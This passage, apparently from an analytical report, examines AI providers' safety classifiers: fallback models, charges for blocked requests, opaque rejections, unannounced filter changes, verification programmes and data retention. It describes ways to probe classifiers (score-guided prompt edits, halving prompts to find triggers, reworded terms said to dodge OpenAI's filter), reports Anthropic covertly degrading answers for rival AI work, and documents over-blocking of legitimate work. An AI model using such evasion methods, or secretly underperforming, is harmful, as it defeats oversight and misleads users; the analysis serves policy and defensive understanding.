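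The wait also depends on when the classifier blocks the answer. If it stops a non-streamed answer after 3.5 seconds, the API discards the partial text and the fallback model starts over, so the user waits 8.5 seconds. In a streamed answer, the fallback model continues from the text already on the screen.

In a long conversation, Anthropic reduces repeated delays by sending later turns straight to the fallback model. In the example, later turns would take 5 seconds instead of 6. When Fable 5 launched in June 2026, Anthropic did this only for non-streaming requests, so users of a streaming chat application could wait through a failed first attempt on turn after turn. Anthropic has since extended this to streaming requests.

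### When a customer pays for a block

At the launch of Fable 5, Anthropic charged nothing for a request blocked before any output and didn't count it against the customer's rate limit, the cap on how much a customer can send in a given period. By September it had changed both rules. All blocked requests now count against the limit, and Anthropic charges for some of them:

| Reason for the block | Charge if the model has produced no output |
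|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | No |
| Biology | Yes |
| Help with developing competing AI models | Yes |
| Attempts to extract the model's reasoning | Yes |
| Other harms, or no named reason | No |

If a block comes partway through an answer, Anthropic charges for the prompt and the text already sent, whatever the reason for the block. Microsoft's terms for Azure are less generous, with a charge for evaluating any prompt that the filter blocks, and for both the prompt and the partial answer when the filter stops the output. Under these rules, the integrator whose vaccination assistant couldn't answer a question about autism would have paid for each failed request.

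Anthropic says it charges for blocked requests to disrupt coordinated attacks on its safeguards, and only in categories where it measures few false positives. That limit should protect a student whose harmless biology questions now rarely trigger the classifier, but it does little for a virologist, who pays for legitimate dual-use requests that Anthropic blocks on purpose.

A single blocked request costs little. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about language models, gives the price of Fable 5.2 as $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. At that price, a biology block on a 20,000-token prompt costs up to 16 cents, and the fallback model's answer is extra. *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (Axios, 2026) gives the price of Fable 5.1 as $10 per million input tokens, so the same block would have cost up to 20 cents on that model. A laboratory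 whose automated system ran into 500 such blocks a day would pay up to $80 a day on Fable 5.2 for the blocked requests alone.

The charge may not discourage a determined attacker either. Anthropic's testers sent 198,000 prompts when they attacked the 2026 classifiers. Sending that many prompts of 2,000 tokens each would cost about $3,200 at Fable 5.2's input price, which would deter a hobbyist more than a well-funded group. Anthropic can also suspend accounts, which probably does more to stop people from trying thousands of variations.

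### The price of switching models

Retrying a request on a fallback model can cost more than an ordinary request because of caching. In a long conversation, the provider can store its work on the earlier text and charge less to reuse it. Each model needs its own cache, so the fallback model has to process the whole conversation from the beginning.

Reading from a cache costs 10% of the normal input price, while writing a new one costs 125% if the cache lasts five minutes and 200% if it lasts an hour (Bricken, Murag and Grace, 2026, *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5*). In a coding session with 100,000 tokens of history, switching models would therefore make that history 12.5 or 20 times as expensive to process for one turn.

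Anthropic refunds the extra cost of changing caches through a fallback credit, so the customer pays as if the conversation had been on the second model all along. The credit is automatic for developers who use Anthropic's server-side fallback or the retry tool in its software development kits. Customers still pay for the fallback answer and, in the categories that Anthropic bills, for the blocked request.

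Integrators who write their own retry code have to claim the credit themselves. According to Anthropic's *Fallback credit*, the blocked response includes a code that expires after five minutes. The retry has to repeat the system prompt, messages and list of tools exactly, and a difference in certain headers can also invalidate the claim. Requests sent in batches and requests blocked on the small Claude Haiku 5.5 model get no credit.

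In one unusual case, the customer can pay twice for the same work. If the model ran a web search or code on Anthropic's servers before the block, the customer can redeem the credit only by continuing the partial answer. If the request also demands a fixed output format, the answer can't be continued, so the customer has to give up the credit, and a retry runs the tools and charges for them again. Anthropic recommends telling the caller about the cost or the error instead of retrying silently.

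Integrators also need spare capacity on the fallback model. If that model has reached its own rate limit, the API returns the block without trying the fallback. This is most likely when traffic is heavy, for example when a security team sends far more requests than usual during an attack.

For most customers, the staff time spent dealing with a blocked request will cost more than the tokens. If an analyst costs an employer $60 an hour, 16 cents pays for about ten seconds of work, which is hardly long enough to read the notice and decide how to reword the request.

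## Unexplained rejections and filters that change without notice

When providers block a request, they usually name only a broad subject, such as cybersecurity, so an analyst who wants to reword the request has to guess what triggered the filter. Providers also change their filters without changing the model's name, so an application can start failing even though the integrator hasn't changed it.

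### What the integrator's software receives

Every response from a web service carries a status code, such as 200 for success or a code in the 400s for a rejected request. Integrators commonly track how often they get error codes and alert an engineer when the number rises. This monitoring catches some blocks but misses others because providers report them differently.

| Service | If a filter stops the prompt | If a filter stops the answer | Reason given |
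|---|---|---|---|
| Azure | An error | A normal response marked "content_filter" | Category and severity |
| Claude | A normal response marked "refusal", with no text | The same mark, after some text | One of five categories, or none, and a short sentence |
| Gemini | A normal response with a block reason and no answer | A normal response whose finish reason names the block | A broad reason and, for the adjustable filters, a category and a rough probability |
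| OpenAI (cybersecurity checks) | An error coded "cyber_policy" | A delay, then possibly no text | The policy area |

Claude's format is the easiest to overlook. According to Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals*, monitoring that relies only on error rates won't detect blocks. If a customer submits many requests as a batch, the API lists a blocked one as "succeeded". A publisher that summarises 10,000 manuscripts overnight could see 10,000 successes in its log and discover weeks later that some summaries are empty. In Managed Agents, Anthropic's service for running agents on its own servers, a blocked turn can carry the same "end_turn" label as a turn that finished normally, so the integrator's software has to check a second field to tell them apart.

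Fallback to another model makes blocks even harder to notice. When one model declines a request and a weaker one takes over, the API puts a marker in the response. But if later turns go straight to the weaker model, Anthropic adds no marker to them, because no model declined them. An integrator that counts markers will undercount the answers that came from the weaker model. The full record is in the usage data, which many developers check only for billing.

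Blocks can also distort a company's choice of model. According to *Fallbacks*, a UK AI Security Institute guide to the testing tool Inspect, a blocked task typically scores zero, the same as a task the model tried and failed. A company that compares two models this way could reject the better one because some of its tasks were blocked. Inspect has a setting that treats each block as an error instead, but testers have to switch it on.

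Developers who connect their own tools to ChatGPT may have no record of a blocked call. In *ChatGPT App MCP tool calls blocked by OpenAI safety checks*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, several developers describe harmless calls that ChatGPT stopped before they reached the developer's server, so the server logged nothing. (MCP is a standard for connecting models to outside software.) Users saw a message advising them to "double check what you are sending". Some of the calls went through on a second try, so the cause could as easily have been an ordinary bug as an overcautious filter, and the developers couldn't tell which from the message.

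### What a category leaves out

The explanation Anthropic gives for a block mostly repeats the block's category. For a cybersecurity block, it can read "This request was declined because it could enable cyber harm." Anthropic warns developers not to write software that depends on the wording, because it may change. Some blocks have no category, and Anthropic describes this as normal and permanent.

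None of the four services normally identifies the words that caused a block or the version of the filter that made the decision. Azure comes closest to identifying the words when it filters asynchronously, because it marks the part of the answer it flagged. Azure also gives rough severity levels and Google gives rough probabilities, but Anthropic and OpenAI give no score for their cybersecurity and biology checks.

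Even customers who are told the category and severity of a block may be unable to fix the prompt. *Azure OpenAI API* (Bell, 2026) describes a start-up that handles sensitive data and had loosened Azure's filters to block only high-risk text. Azure then blocked a prompt in one category. The team found nothing in it that seemed high-risk, but removed everything that anyone might misconstrue, some of it "a real stretch". Azure blocked the prompt again. Microsoft rejected the start-up's application for looser filters and gave a one-word reason, "Unmanaged", which meant that the start-up lacked a customer status that Microsoft requires and wasn't granting.

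Bell's team may have removed the wrong passages, or the filter may have reacted to the meaning of the whole prompt rather than to particular words. The team knew the category of harm and the severity rating the filter had assigned, but still couldn't fix the prompt.

### Whether explanations help attackers

Providers have a good reason to withhold their filters' exact scores. An attacker who could see the score could write a program that changes one phrase, resends the prompt, keeps the change if the score fell, and repeats this thousands of times. If the service returns only "blocked" or "allowed", most small changes make no visible difference, so the attacker learns much less from each attempt.

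The case for hiding which words triggered the filter is weaker. Suppose one sentence in a 32-sentence prompt triggers the filter by itself. If the provider identified that sentence, an attacker would need one request to find it. Otherwise, the attacker can send half the sentences, see whether the filter blocks them, and keep halving the part that contains the trigger, which takes five requests. An honest integrator needs the same five and may have to do the work by hand. The extra blocked requests could also make the integrator's account look suspicious.

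Providers seem to have no good reason to hide a filter's version, the date it last changed, or whether the prompt or the answer caused a block. An attacker can detect a filter change by resending an old jailbreak, but an honest integrator has no jailbreaks to resend and may spend days looking for a fault in its own code.

Anthropic gives developers detailed help with one category, attempts to extract the model's reasoning. It tells them that the usual cause is an instruction to write out the model's thinking, for example in a "scratchpad" section or a field named "reasoning", which may be in a system prompt or a tool description. It then points them to a permitted alternative, a summary of the reasoning. This advice mainly helps honest developers, who can usually manage with the summary, because someone trying to copy the model presumably wants the full text. In the same guide, Anthropic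 says little about cybersecurity and biology except that harmless work can also trigger the filter.

OpenAI is more open about Auto-review, a feature of its coding agent Codex. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes how a separate agent approves or denies actions that would take Codex outside its sandbox, the restricted area where it works. Before Auto-review, users either approved such actions one by one or gave Codex full access. When the reviewer denies an action, OpenAI passes the reviewer's reasons to Codex with an instruction not to seek the same result by another route. OpenAI ends the turn after three denials in a row or ten among the last 50 reviews.

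That doesn't prove that a provider could safely explain its weapons filters. Auto-review protects users from their own agent's mistakes, and a user who wants to get round it can choose full access. But giving a reason while capping further attempts could work elsewhere too. Providers already track accounts that repeatedly trigger their filters, so they could explain the first few blocks more fully to an honest customer without letting an attacker collect thousands of explanations.

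When providers say little about why they reject requests, users make up their own explanations. *The Guardian False-Positive Crisis*, an article on a blog about Codex, lists words that supposedly set off OpenAI's cybersecurity classifier, including "token", "payload binding" and even "risk". It suggests writing "credential-leak issue" instead of "token exfiltration vulnerability". The list comes from complaints on GitHub, and OpenAI hasn't confirmed it. Honest developers who follow the advice may be rewording their prompts for nothing, and if it does work, attackers can use it just as easily.

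OpenAI has since updated Codex to give "clearer safety-block explanations" and offer safer follow-up prompts that a user can select, according to Releasebot's *Codex Updates & Release Notes*, which collects the company's announcements. The update came out on 29 October 2026.

### The safeguard Anthropic hid in Fable 5

Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 with one safeguard that gave users no sign when it acted. If the system detected work on cutting-edge AI development, such as building the infrastructure to train large models, Fable 5 would still answer, but Anthropic would deliberately make the answer less useful. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reported that this safeguard was described in a paragraph of the model's 319-page system card, the document that sets out its safety testing. The cybersecurity and biology safeguards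 did notify users of a switch to another model.

This was an extreme application of the argument for secrecy. A blocked rival knows to rephrase the request or open another account, while one who gets a mediocre answer may just accept it. Anthropic defended the measure as a way to avoid helping "the actors most willing to violate these terms", which ban using Claude to develop competing models.

But an honest user couldn't tell a weakened answer from an ordinary mistake, so every engineer working on AI had a reason to doubt every answer, even though Anthropic estimated that the safeguard would affect only about 0.03% of traffic. At that rate, a tester who sent random requests would need about 10,000 of them for a 95% chance of including even one affected request, and then wouldn't know which one it was. People also don't report false positives they can't see, so Anthropic would have lost the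 complaints that could help it correct the classifier.

Researchers objected within hours. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called it "appalling" to lose access in an underhand way. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on technology policy, said it strengthened the argument that AI companies use safety to justify monopolistic behaviour. Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI pointed out that Anthropic could still use its best model for the research it was hindering elsewhere. Some of these critics depend on open research or build models that compete with Anthropic's, but Goldman found that safety experts who usually side with the company also objected.

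The next day Anthropic said it would make the safeguard visible. A spokesperson apologised and told Goldman, "We made the wrong tradeoff." The company also warned that users might see more false positives while it refined its classifiers.

Anthropic still blocks requests for help developing competing models, but its API now puts these blocks in their own category, "frontier_llm", so affected developers at least know to try another model. Anthropic acknowledges that harmless machine-learning work can trigger these blocks.

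OpenAI also moved some customers to a weaker model before it could tell all of them. When it began rerouting suspicious requests away from GPT-5.3-Codex, only a test version of its command-line program showed a notice, and OpenAI promised to add one to its other applications within days. This looks more like unfinished software than deliberate concealment, but a developer who got a worse answer that week was in the same position as a Fable 5 user.

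### A stricter classifier under the same name

Fable 5 changed again on 1 July, when it returned from its export-control suspension with the classifier that Anthropic had trained to stop the Amazon researchers' bypass. The underlying model was the same, but the new filter interrupted routine coding and debugging more often. An integrator that had tested a code-review tool on Fable 5 in early June was now running it behind a filter it had never tested.

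On 30 June, Anthropic did warn that this change would cause extra false blocks, and trade publications repeated the warning, including Infosecurity Magazine in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*. But customers had only a day's notice, and they couldn't make use of it without access to the model. The warning also didn't include an estimate of how many more harmless requests the classifier would block. Integrators had no way to know whether to expect a rise from 1% to 1.1% of coding requests, which would hardly matter, or from 1% to 5%, which could make an automated coding tool unusable.

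A provider that discovers a dangerous jailbreak can't give attackers a month's warning before it closes the gap. Anthropic says that for the most severe cases it will start deploying defences as soon as it confirms the severity. The July change was less urgent because Fable 5 was unavailable while Anthropic built the classifier, so nobody could exploit the gap. The company could therefore have published a test result for false blocks alongside its figure of over 99% for stopping the bypass.

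Anthropic is working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a scale for judging jailbreaks, which could help providers decide how much notice to give customers before changing filters. The scale measures how much a jailbreak adds to what an attacker can already do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone can turn it into a real attack, and how easily others can find it. The Amazon technique would presumably have scored low on the first measure, because weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities. Providers could change filters immediately for severe jailbreaks and give some days' warning for minor ones, though Anthropic hasn't proposed this. The company has promised to share new safeguards with the US government for independent testing, but it makes no similar offer to the businesses whose products the safeguards affect.

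### The Codex rollback

According to *The Guardian False-Positive Crisis*, OpenAI changed the instructions for Auto-review, which it also calls Guardian, in version 0.144.0 of Codex on 9 July. Auto-review then misclassified ordinary uploads of code to private online repositories as attempts to steal data, so OpenAI reportedly restored the old instructions in version 0.144.2 on 13 July.

OpenAI's release note for 0.144.2, as the article quotes it, supports part of this. It describes restoring the previous review policy "after rolling back a prompting regression", a fault caused by a change to the reviewer's instructions. The quoted note doesn't mention code uploads, data theft or false blocks. For those claims the article cites the notes for 0.144.0, but notes published with a version can hardly describe the complaints that followed it. Tech Dev Notes' *Codex CLI 0.144.0* (2026), an automated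 summary, confirms the release date but lists no change to the reviewer. The rollback is therefore fairly well supported, but the story about code uploads is still secondhand.

If the story is right, a small edit can change how a filter classifies a common, harmless action. The case also shows an advantage of Auto-review over a mandatory safeguard. OpenAI fixed the fault by releasing a new version of the Codex program, so at least part of the reviewer's behaviour evidently comes with that program. A careful company could have stayed on the earlier version until others had tried the new one, or gone back to approving actions by hand. Fable 5's users had neither option when Anthropic introduced the new classifier, because it runs on Anthropic's servers.

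### What a pinned version covers

Some providers let customers pin a model version, so their application keeps using it after the provider releases a newer one. OpenAI promises in *GPT-5.6 Cyber* that such snapshots keep "performance and behavior" consistent, but the promise doesn't mention the filters around the model. OpenAI lists only one snapshot of GPT-5.6 Cyber, a model for security work, and it has the same name as the model, so customers have no dated version to choose.

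Anthropic changed Fable 5's safeguards twice while customers were still using the model. The July classifier made them stricter on routine coding, and the August update relaxed them on everyday biology. Customers couldn't have avoided either change by pinning the model.

It would be hard for a provider to let customers keep using an older version of a mandatory filter, because attackers could do the same and would choose a version with a known weakness. But a provider could still apply every change to everyone and publish a dated list of the changes, with the subjects affected and the expected effect on harmless requests.

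In their guides, the providers mostly reserve the right to change their safeguards. OpenAI tells developers that its criteria for restricting users may change with real-world usage or new model releases. Anthropic says it will keep updating its classifiers as it learns about new jailbreaks, and that it may change which blocks it charges for. Neither company promises advance notice alongside these statements.

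Integrators can control one part of the process by choosing which models handle blocked requests. By default, Anthropic chooses the fallback model and can change it later, and it does not publish the list of fallbacks. An integrator that names its own fallback models knows which ones may answer and can test them beforehand.

A prompt can also get different treatment because the account's recent history has changed, even if the model and the filter have not. OpenAI temporarily applies extra checks to accounts with a recent run of risky-looking requests, and new activity can extend them. When OpenAI introduced these checks, it said that work in Codex could affect the same account's requests in ChatGPT, and vice versa. A developer who spends Monday testing an exploit in Codex may therefore find on Tuesday that unrelated questions in ChatGPT take longer, which would look like a change to the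 filter.

### Finding a change by rerunning prompts

An integrator that can't count on being told about filter changes can check for them by sending the same set of harmless prompts, typical of its own work, every week. Suppose the provider blocks 5 of 500 prompts (1%) in one run and 20 (4%) in a later one. If nothing had changed, two random samples would differ this much only about once in 400 comparisons, so the integrator can be confident that something changed.

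Smaller changes are much harder to detect. The number of prompts needed in each run is roughly:

*n* ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the block rates before and after the change. The value 1.96 limits false alarms to 5% of comparisons in which nothing has changed (the significance level), and 0.84 gives an 80% chance of noticing a real change (the power). Detecting a rise from 1% to 4% takes about 420 prompts per run. Detecting a rise from 1% to 1.5% takes about 7,700, because the difference is one-sixth as large and the formula divides by its square. With only 500 prompts, the integrator would notice the smaller rise about one time in ten, though it would block 500 more requests a day for a business that sends 100,000.

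The formula assumes that each run uses a separate random sample. Sending the same prompts each time can detect a change with fewer prompts, because the integrator can look only at those whose result changed. If chance were the only cause, a prompt would be as likely to go from blocked to allowed as from allowed to blocked. Six new blocks and no newly allowed prompts would be a fairly strong sign of a stricter filter, since chance would produce such a one-sided result only about 3% of the time. If results rarely vary by chance, about 1,600 prompts give an 80% probability of seeing at least six new blocks after the block rate rises from 1% to 1.5%. More prompts would be needed if the filter sometimes lets the same request through on a second try, as some ChatGPT developers reported.

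The integrator should run the test on Claude without fallback, because a prompt that caused a fallback less than an hour earlier may otherwise go straight to the second model, and the result will reflect the earlier decision. On OpenAI's services, a large set of security prompts could itself trigger the extra checks on the account. Using a separate account avoids disturbing the real application, but its different history may lead to different treatment. An integrator that runs the comparison every week at the 5% level should expect two or three false alarms a year.

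A busy integrator can also count blocks in its live traffic, where it may collect 7,700 requests within an hour. But live traffic changes too. If a security company signs up as a customer, the block rate will rise even though the filter is the same. Rerunning the fixed prompts can then help the integrator tell whether a change in the block rate came from the provider or from its own customers.

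## Whether verifying customers removes the cost

An integrator can't loosen a filter that the provider has tightened. If the filter covers hacking or biology, the integrator can only ask to be treated differently from the public. Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft each have a programme for such requests.

### Who can apply, and for what

Anthropic's programme for security professionals had a single level of access until October 2026, when the company split it into three tiers. Anthropic acknowledged in *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) that the safeguards on its generally available models "block most cyber work". OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber is now called Daybreak and has two tiers, Blue and Red. The table is based on Anthropic's applicant guide, *Cyber Verification Program*, and OpenAI's overview of Daybreak.

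| Tier | Who can apply | Work it opens up | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Defense Access | Organisations, and individuals on a paid plan | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming that a vulnerability is real | Two days |
| Anthropic Red Team Access | Organisations, up to 75 users | Penetration testing, exploit development | Two weeks, currently longer |
| Anthropic Specialized Access | Organisations, up to 25 users | Attack tests on systems such as power grids and transfers between banks | None |
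| OpenAI Daybreak Blue | Organisations, and adults on a paid plan | Incident response, malware analysis, checking patches | None published |
| OpenAI Daybreak Red | Organisations | Penetration testing, exploit development, specialised cyber models | None published |

Anthropic still prohibits some things in every tier, including mass destruction of data, extortion, physical damage and any request with a stated malicious purpose. OpenAI limits its customers to systems they own or have explicit permission to test.

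Defense Access, Anthropic's lowest tier, covers malware analysis and incident response. Anthropic's July list for Fable 5 classed both as benign, and Anthropic promised to allow them. An earlier October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* warned that the classifiers on general models might interrupt malware analysis, and told professionals whose work was blocked to apply. Defense Access is therefore partly a remedy for false blocks, but customers have to apply for it.

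Daybreak Blue loosens the safeguards on GPT-6 Sol and several older models, but not on GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.2 Astra or GPT-6.2 Sol. A verified incident responder therefore has to choose between OpenAI's best model with standard safeguards and an older model with looser ones. OpenAI is working on loosening Astra's safeguards for Blue users. Anthropic's Defense Access already includes the company's strongest model, Mythos 5.2.

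The Cyber Verification Program does not help biologists, because it leaves the biology safeguards unchanged. Anthropic has a separate Life Sciences Verification Program, and biomedical organisations can apply for Mythos 5.2. OpenAI limits its biology programme to select institutions that have service agreements with it, and considers their biosafety and security controls before granting access. OpenAI acknowledges in *Life Science Research Special Access Program* that its standard safeguards "can create high friction for some researchers".

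Microsoft still accepts applications for modified content filters on Azure only from customers who are already managed. Better evidence wouldn't have helped the start-up it rejected as "Unmanaged", because the start-up lacked managed status and couldn't get it.

### What applicants hand over

An individual who applies to Anthropic must show a physical government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. OpenAI also checks identity and requires a hardware security key, a small device that proves who is signing in. Enrolling disables passwords and sign-in codes sent by email or text, so someone who loses every key may permanently lose the account.

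Organisations give Anthropic their legal name, address and registration number, and describe their security work. For Red Team Access they must also attest to background checks, company-controlled devices and limits on outgoing network traffic. A testing firm also needs one proof in its own name, such as an accreditation or a recent credit for finding a catalogued vulnerability. A smaller firm without this proof needs a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services, two testers with certificates in offensive security, and a redacted report, contract document or client reference from the past 12 months.

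Defense Access also requires engineering work. From 15 December 2026, it will no longer allow long-lived API keys, the stored codes that identify a customer's software to the provider. Anthropic recommends that customers move to short-lived credentials now.

Much of this effort is the same for a team of two as for a team of fifty. Suppose that applying and changing the security set-up takes 40 hours, that each analyst loses an hour a week to blocks, and that approval prevents 80% of that loss. A team of 50 recovers 40 hours a week and breaks even after one week. A team of two recovers 1.6 hours a week and needs 25 weeks. These numbers are invented, but any fixed amount of work favours large teams in this way.

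Although two days is quick for a review, it is a long wait for an analyst with an intruder in the network, so a security team has to apply before it needs access. A penetration-testing firm waits longer because its first approval covers only work on its own systems. It needs a second approval to work for clients, which takes about a week. If the reviews run one after the other and meet their targets, the firm waits about three weeks. Firms that qualify for a lower tier of access get it in the meantime.

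Approval alone may not change anything. On Anthropic's API, an administrator has to assign the access to a separate workspace, and if a company exceeds its seat limit for Red Team Access, every workspace loses access until the company is back within the limit. OpenAI leaves Daybreak off by default. Starting with GPT-6.1 Terra, software that doesn't name a Daybreak tier in its request gets the standard safeguards, whereas earlier models defaulted to the highest tier available. An approved team whose software doesn't name a tier could therefore see more blocked requests after upgrading its model.

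Neither company appears to publish how many applicants it turns down. Anthropic lets rejected applicants reapply after seven days, which helps those who sent the wrong document. OpenAI warns that a contract or purchase doesn't guarantee access.

### Honest customers who don't fit

A freelance penetration tester can't apply for either company's penetration-testing tier as an individual. Registering a business may not be enough, since a sole tester with no accreditation or recent credit for finding a vulnerability can't supply the two certified testers Anthropic asks for. Independent researchers and bug bounty hunters fare better because Defense Access lets them confirm a vulnerability, although developing an exploit requires the tier above.

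Some firms may fail verification for reasons they can't change. Anthropic considers the legal environment an applicant works in, including the risk that someone could compel it to share its access. It is also more cautious about organisations that mainly serve the military, intelligence agencies or police. These precautions are sensible, but an honest firm can be refused because of its government's powers. Anthropic reviews every organisation for Specialized Access in collaboration with the US government, so a foreign grid operator's access to this tier depends partly on the US government.

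Integrators have a harder problem, because verifying the integrator reveals nothing about its users. Anthropic sorts what they sell into three kinds:

- In a managed service, the firm's own staff use the model and give the client a finished report. Anthropic accepts applications for these.
- In a constrained product, customers use a tool built on the model but can't direct the model or see its raw output. Anthropic accepts applications at the Defense level, provided that it can retain the data.
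- In an unconstrained product, customers can prompt the model or see its answers as written. Anthropic doesn't accept applications yet.

The hypothetical code-review tool is an unconstrained product because its users ask the model their own questions. Its maker could get Defense Access to check its own code, but it would still have to serve customers under the safeguards that apply to the public. If it sent their requests through the approved workspace, it would break the programme's terms and could lose its access.

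The maker could redesign the tool to run fixed checks and return a processed list of findings. It might then qualify as a constrained product, but users could no longer ask questions. On platforms that support it, each user can instead link an account to Anthropic and apply for verification. This solves the identity problem, but some new users will presumably leave if they have to provide a passport.

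Anthropic has been widening this part of the programme. In the earlier October version of its guide, it wasn't reviewing any products. OpenAI bars Daybreak from all customer-facing traffic and refers firms with outside users to a separate partner programme.

### The dispute over stored requests

Verification establishes who opened an account, but a provider also wants to know how it is used afterwards. Anthropic requires everyone in the Cyber Verification Program to accept data retention unless they have an exemption. The same requirement had already caused a wider dispute over Fable 5, which any customer could use without verification.

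From 9 June 2026, Anthropic stored all prompts and answers for Fable 5 and similarly capable models for 30 days, on every platform. According to Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Mythos-class models*, the rule changed nothing for consumer plans, whose data the company already kept. It affected organisations that had negotiated zero data retention, because their agreements didn't cover the newest model.

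Anthropic's reason was that an attacker can spread a job over many sessions and accounts so that each request looks innocent. Stored records could help the provider detect this. Suppose that 2% of an honest user's requests look mildly suspicious, compared with 20% of an attacker's. Blocking every suspicious request would stop 2% of honest requests and let through 80% of the attacker's. But if the provider looks back over 50 requests from each user and acts when at least six were suspicious, it catches about 95% of such attackers and only about one in 2,000 honest users.

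The example assumes that requests are independent, and it wouldn't distinguish an attacker from a penetration tester, whose requests consistently look suspicious. But for most other customers, retaining data could substitute for blocking, and a provider that can't review past requests has more reason to block immediately. OpenAI's practice of blocking individual requests from customers with zero data retention is consistent with this.

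Regulated firms objected anyway. CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* reports that banks, healthcare providers and law firms couldn't adopt the models, because storing proprietary data violates privacy frameworks and the GDPR, the European Union's data-protection law. The GDPR restricts storage but doesn't forbid it, so that claim is too sweeping. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* gives a more believable account. A company that lets another firm hold its data has to notify its customers and update contracts. Some rules also restrict who may read legally privileged documents or drug-safety reports, and a reviewer at Anthropic wouldn't be authorized.

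On 19 August OpenAI previewed Private Safety Processing, which looks for patterns across requests while the customer keeps the content. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) contrasts the plan with Anthropic's June rule, which required 30-day data retention. In September Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which it had designed with more than 100 customers, and gave eligible customers zero data retention on Fable until the system was ready. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Revises Enterprise Data Retention Policy After Customer Pushback* notes that businesses supply most of Anthropic's revenue and that the company was preparing to go public. The June rule still applied to non-enterprise subscribers.

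### Records in the customer's cloud

With Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, the customer stores prompts and answers in its own cloud account, encrypted with its own keys. Anthropic's automated systems, or the cloud provider's on some platforms, scan a rolling window of this traffic for signs of serious misuse or stolen credentials. If they find a pattern, they alert the customer, whose staff investigate. No one at Anthropic can read the conversations.

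Bonifacic (2026), in *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use*, reported on 23 November that enterprise customers could now keep the records on their own servers. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data*, describes the release as a public beta on Anthropic's own platform and Amazon's and Google's clouds, with Microsoft's to follow. According to the sign-up page, *Enterprise Frontier Safeguards*, Anthropic will check companies' eligibility, and applying doesn't guarantee access.

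Anthropic charges nothing for the system, but the customer pays its cloud provider to store and move the data. The larger expense is probably staff. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* points out that the customer now has to staff the alert queue. A bank with a round-the-clock security team can do this, but a 20-person medical software company may have nobody available.

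OpenAI's arrangement is similar, but OpenAI also receives an alert. OpenAI says in *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) that it sees only the category and severity of a suspected problem, which it can use to decide whether to act against the account. The customer gets the full alert and can share the content to appeal. An honest customer flagged by mistake may therefore have to give up some privacy to prove its innocence.

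Convective's *What Zero Data Retention Actually Buys You*, a consultancy's guide, dates the start of OpenAI's rollout to 22 September. OpenAI still keeps API traffic for up to 30 days by default, and customers need approval for zero data retention. With written notice, OpenAI can withdraw zero data retention from particular customers for particular models. In some of those cases, it keeps encrypted records that its staff don't read unless the law requires it. To investigate or prevent a severe risk, its staff may read requests that its classifiers have flagged.

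Sanchit Vir Gogia of the analyst firm Greyhound Research argues in CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026) that zero data retention moves the burden of investigating incidents to the customer without removing it. His argument seems right, and it applies to Anthropic's system too.

Verification doesn't fully solve the privacy problem for security teams. Anthropic plans to let eligible members of the Cyber Verification Program keep their own records once Enterprise Frontier Safeguards is generally available, and a public beta evidently isn't enough. Until then, members need an exemption to avoid data retention. On Amazon Bedrock, where Anthropic's staff can't yet review flagged requests, only organisations with an exemption can join the program. On other platforms, a hospital's security team may have to choose between fewer blocked requests and its usual privacy terms.

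### Stolen accounts and false fronts

Criminals can steal a verified account or trick someone into giving up access to it. Anthropic has seen misuse involving credentials stolen from enterprise customers, and says such cases are hard to detect without monitoring traffic. It doesn't say how many cases it has seen or whether any of the accounts had extra cyber access.

One stolen account could be enough to justify tighter safeguards for a whole group of approved users. Suppose that 1,000 approved users each send 100 requests a day, and a thief using one of their accounts sends 20 harmful ones. About 1 in 5,000 of the group's requests is then harmful, which is twice the rate at which blocking became worthwhile in the earlier cost calculation. If the provider can find and close the stolen account, it doesn't have to tighten the safeguards for everyone else. Finding the account requires some form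 of monitoring, so it is hard for a provider to verify customers and also offer them complete privacy.

The security conditions address the same danger. A stolen API key that expires within seven days is much less useful to a thief than one that works for years, and a thief can't copy a hardware key through a fake login page. These rules protect the arrangement that gives small firms looser safeguards, though the firms may see them as bureaucracy.

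Faked identities are harder to assess, because a successful impostor would have good reason to stay quiet. No case of an impostor passing either company's checks seems to have become public. The live selfie makes a stolen passport less useful, and the one-year registration rule for small testing firms makes a shell company slower to set up. An attacker could still buy an established business or get a job at one. Some of the security controls also rely on the applicant's own attestation.

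Alerting the customer works well against a thief, because the real customer wants to know about the theft, but badly when the customer is the attacker. In that case, the safeguard depends on the checks made when the customer joined, unless the provider's automated systems also act on what they find. OpenAI's design is somewhat stronger here because OpenAI gets its own signal and can suspend the account.

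### What approval leaves in place

Verified access helps most when the provider blocks a customer's work on purpose. A penetration tester can't get exploit code from Fable 5.2, however accurate its classifier becomes, but can get it from Mythos 5.2 with Red Team Access. Because the permission is attached to the account, the tester doesn't have to claim authorisation in the prompt. In the student competition, such claims made the models more likely to refuse.

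Safeguards still block some permitted work by approved users. Anthropic warns of refusals and classifier blocks for permitted work in all three tiers, and OpenAI says some safeguards can apply even with Daybreak Red. Neither appears to publish a block rate for approved customers, so a firm can't calculate in advance whether applying is worth the effort. It could test its own prompts before and after approval, but it would have to complete the application first.

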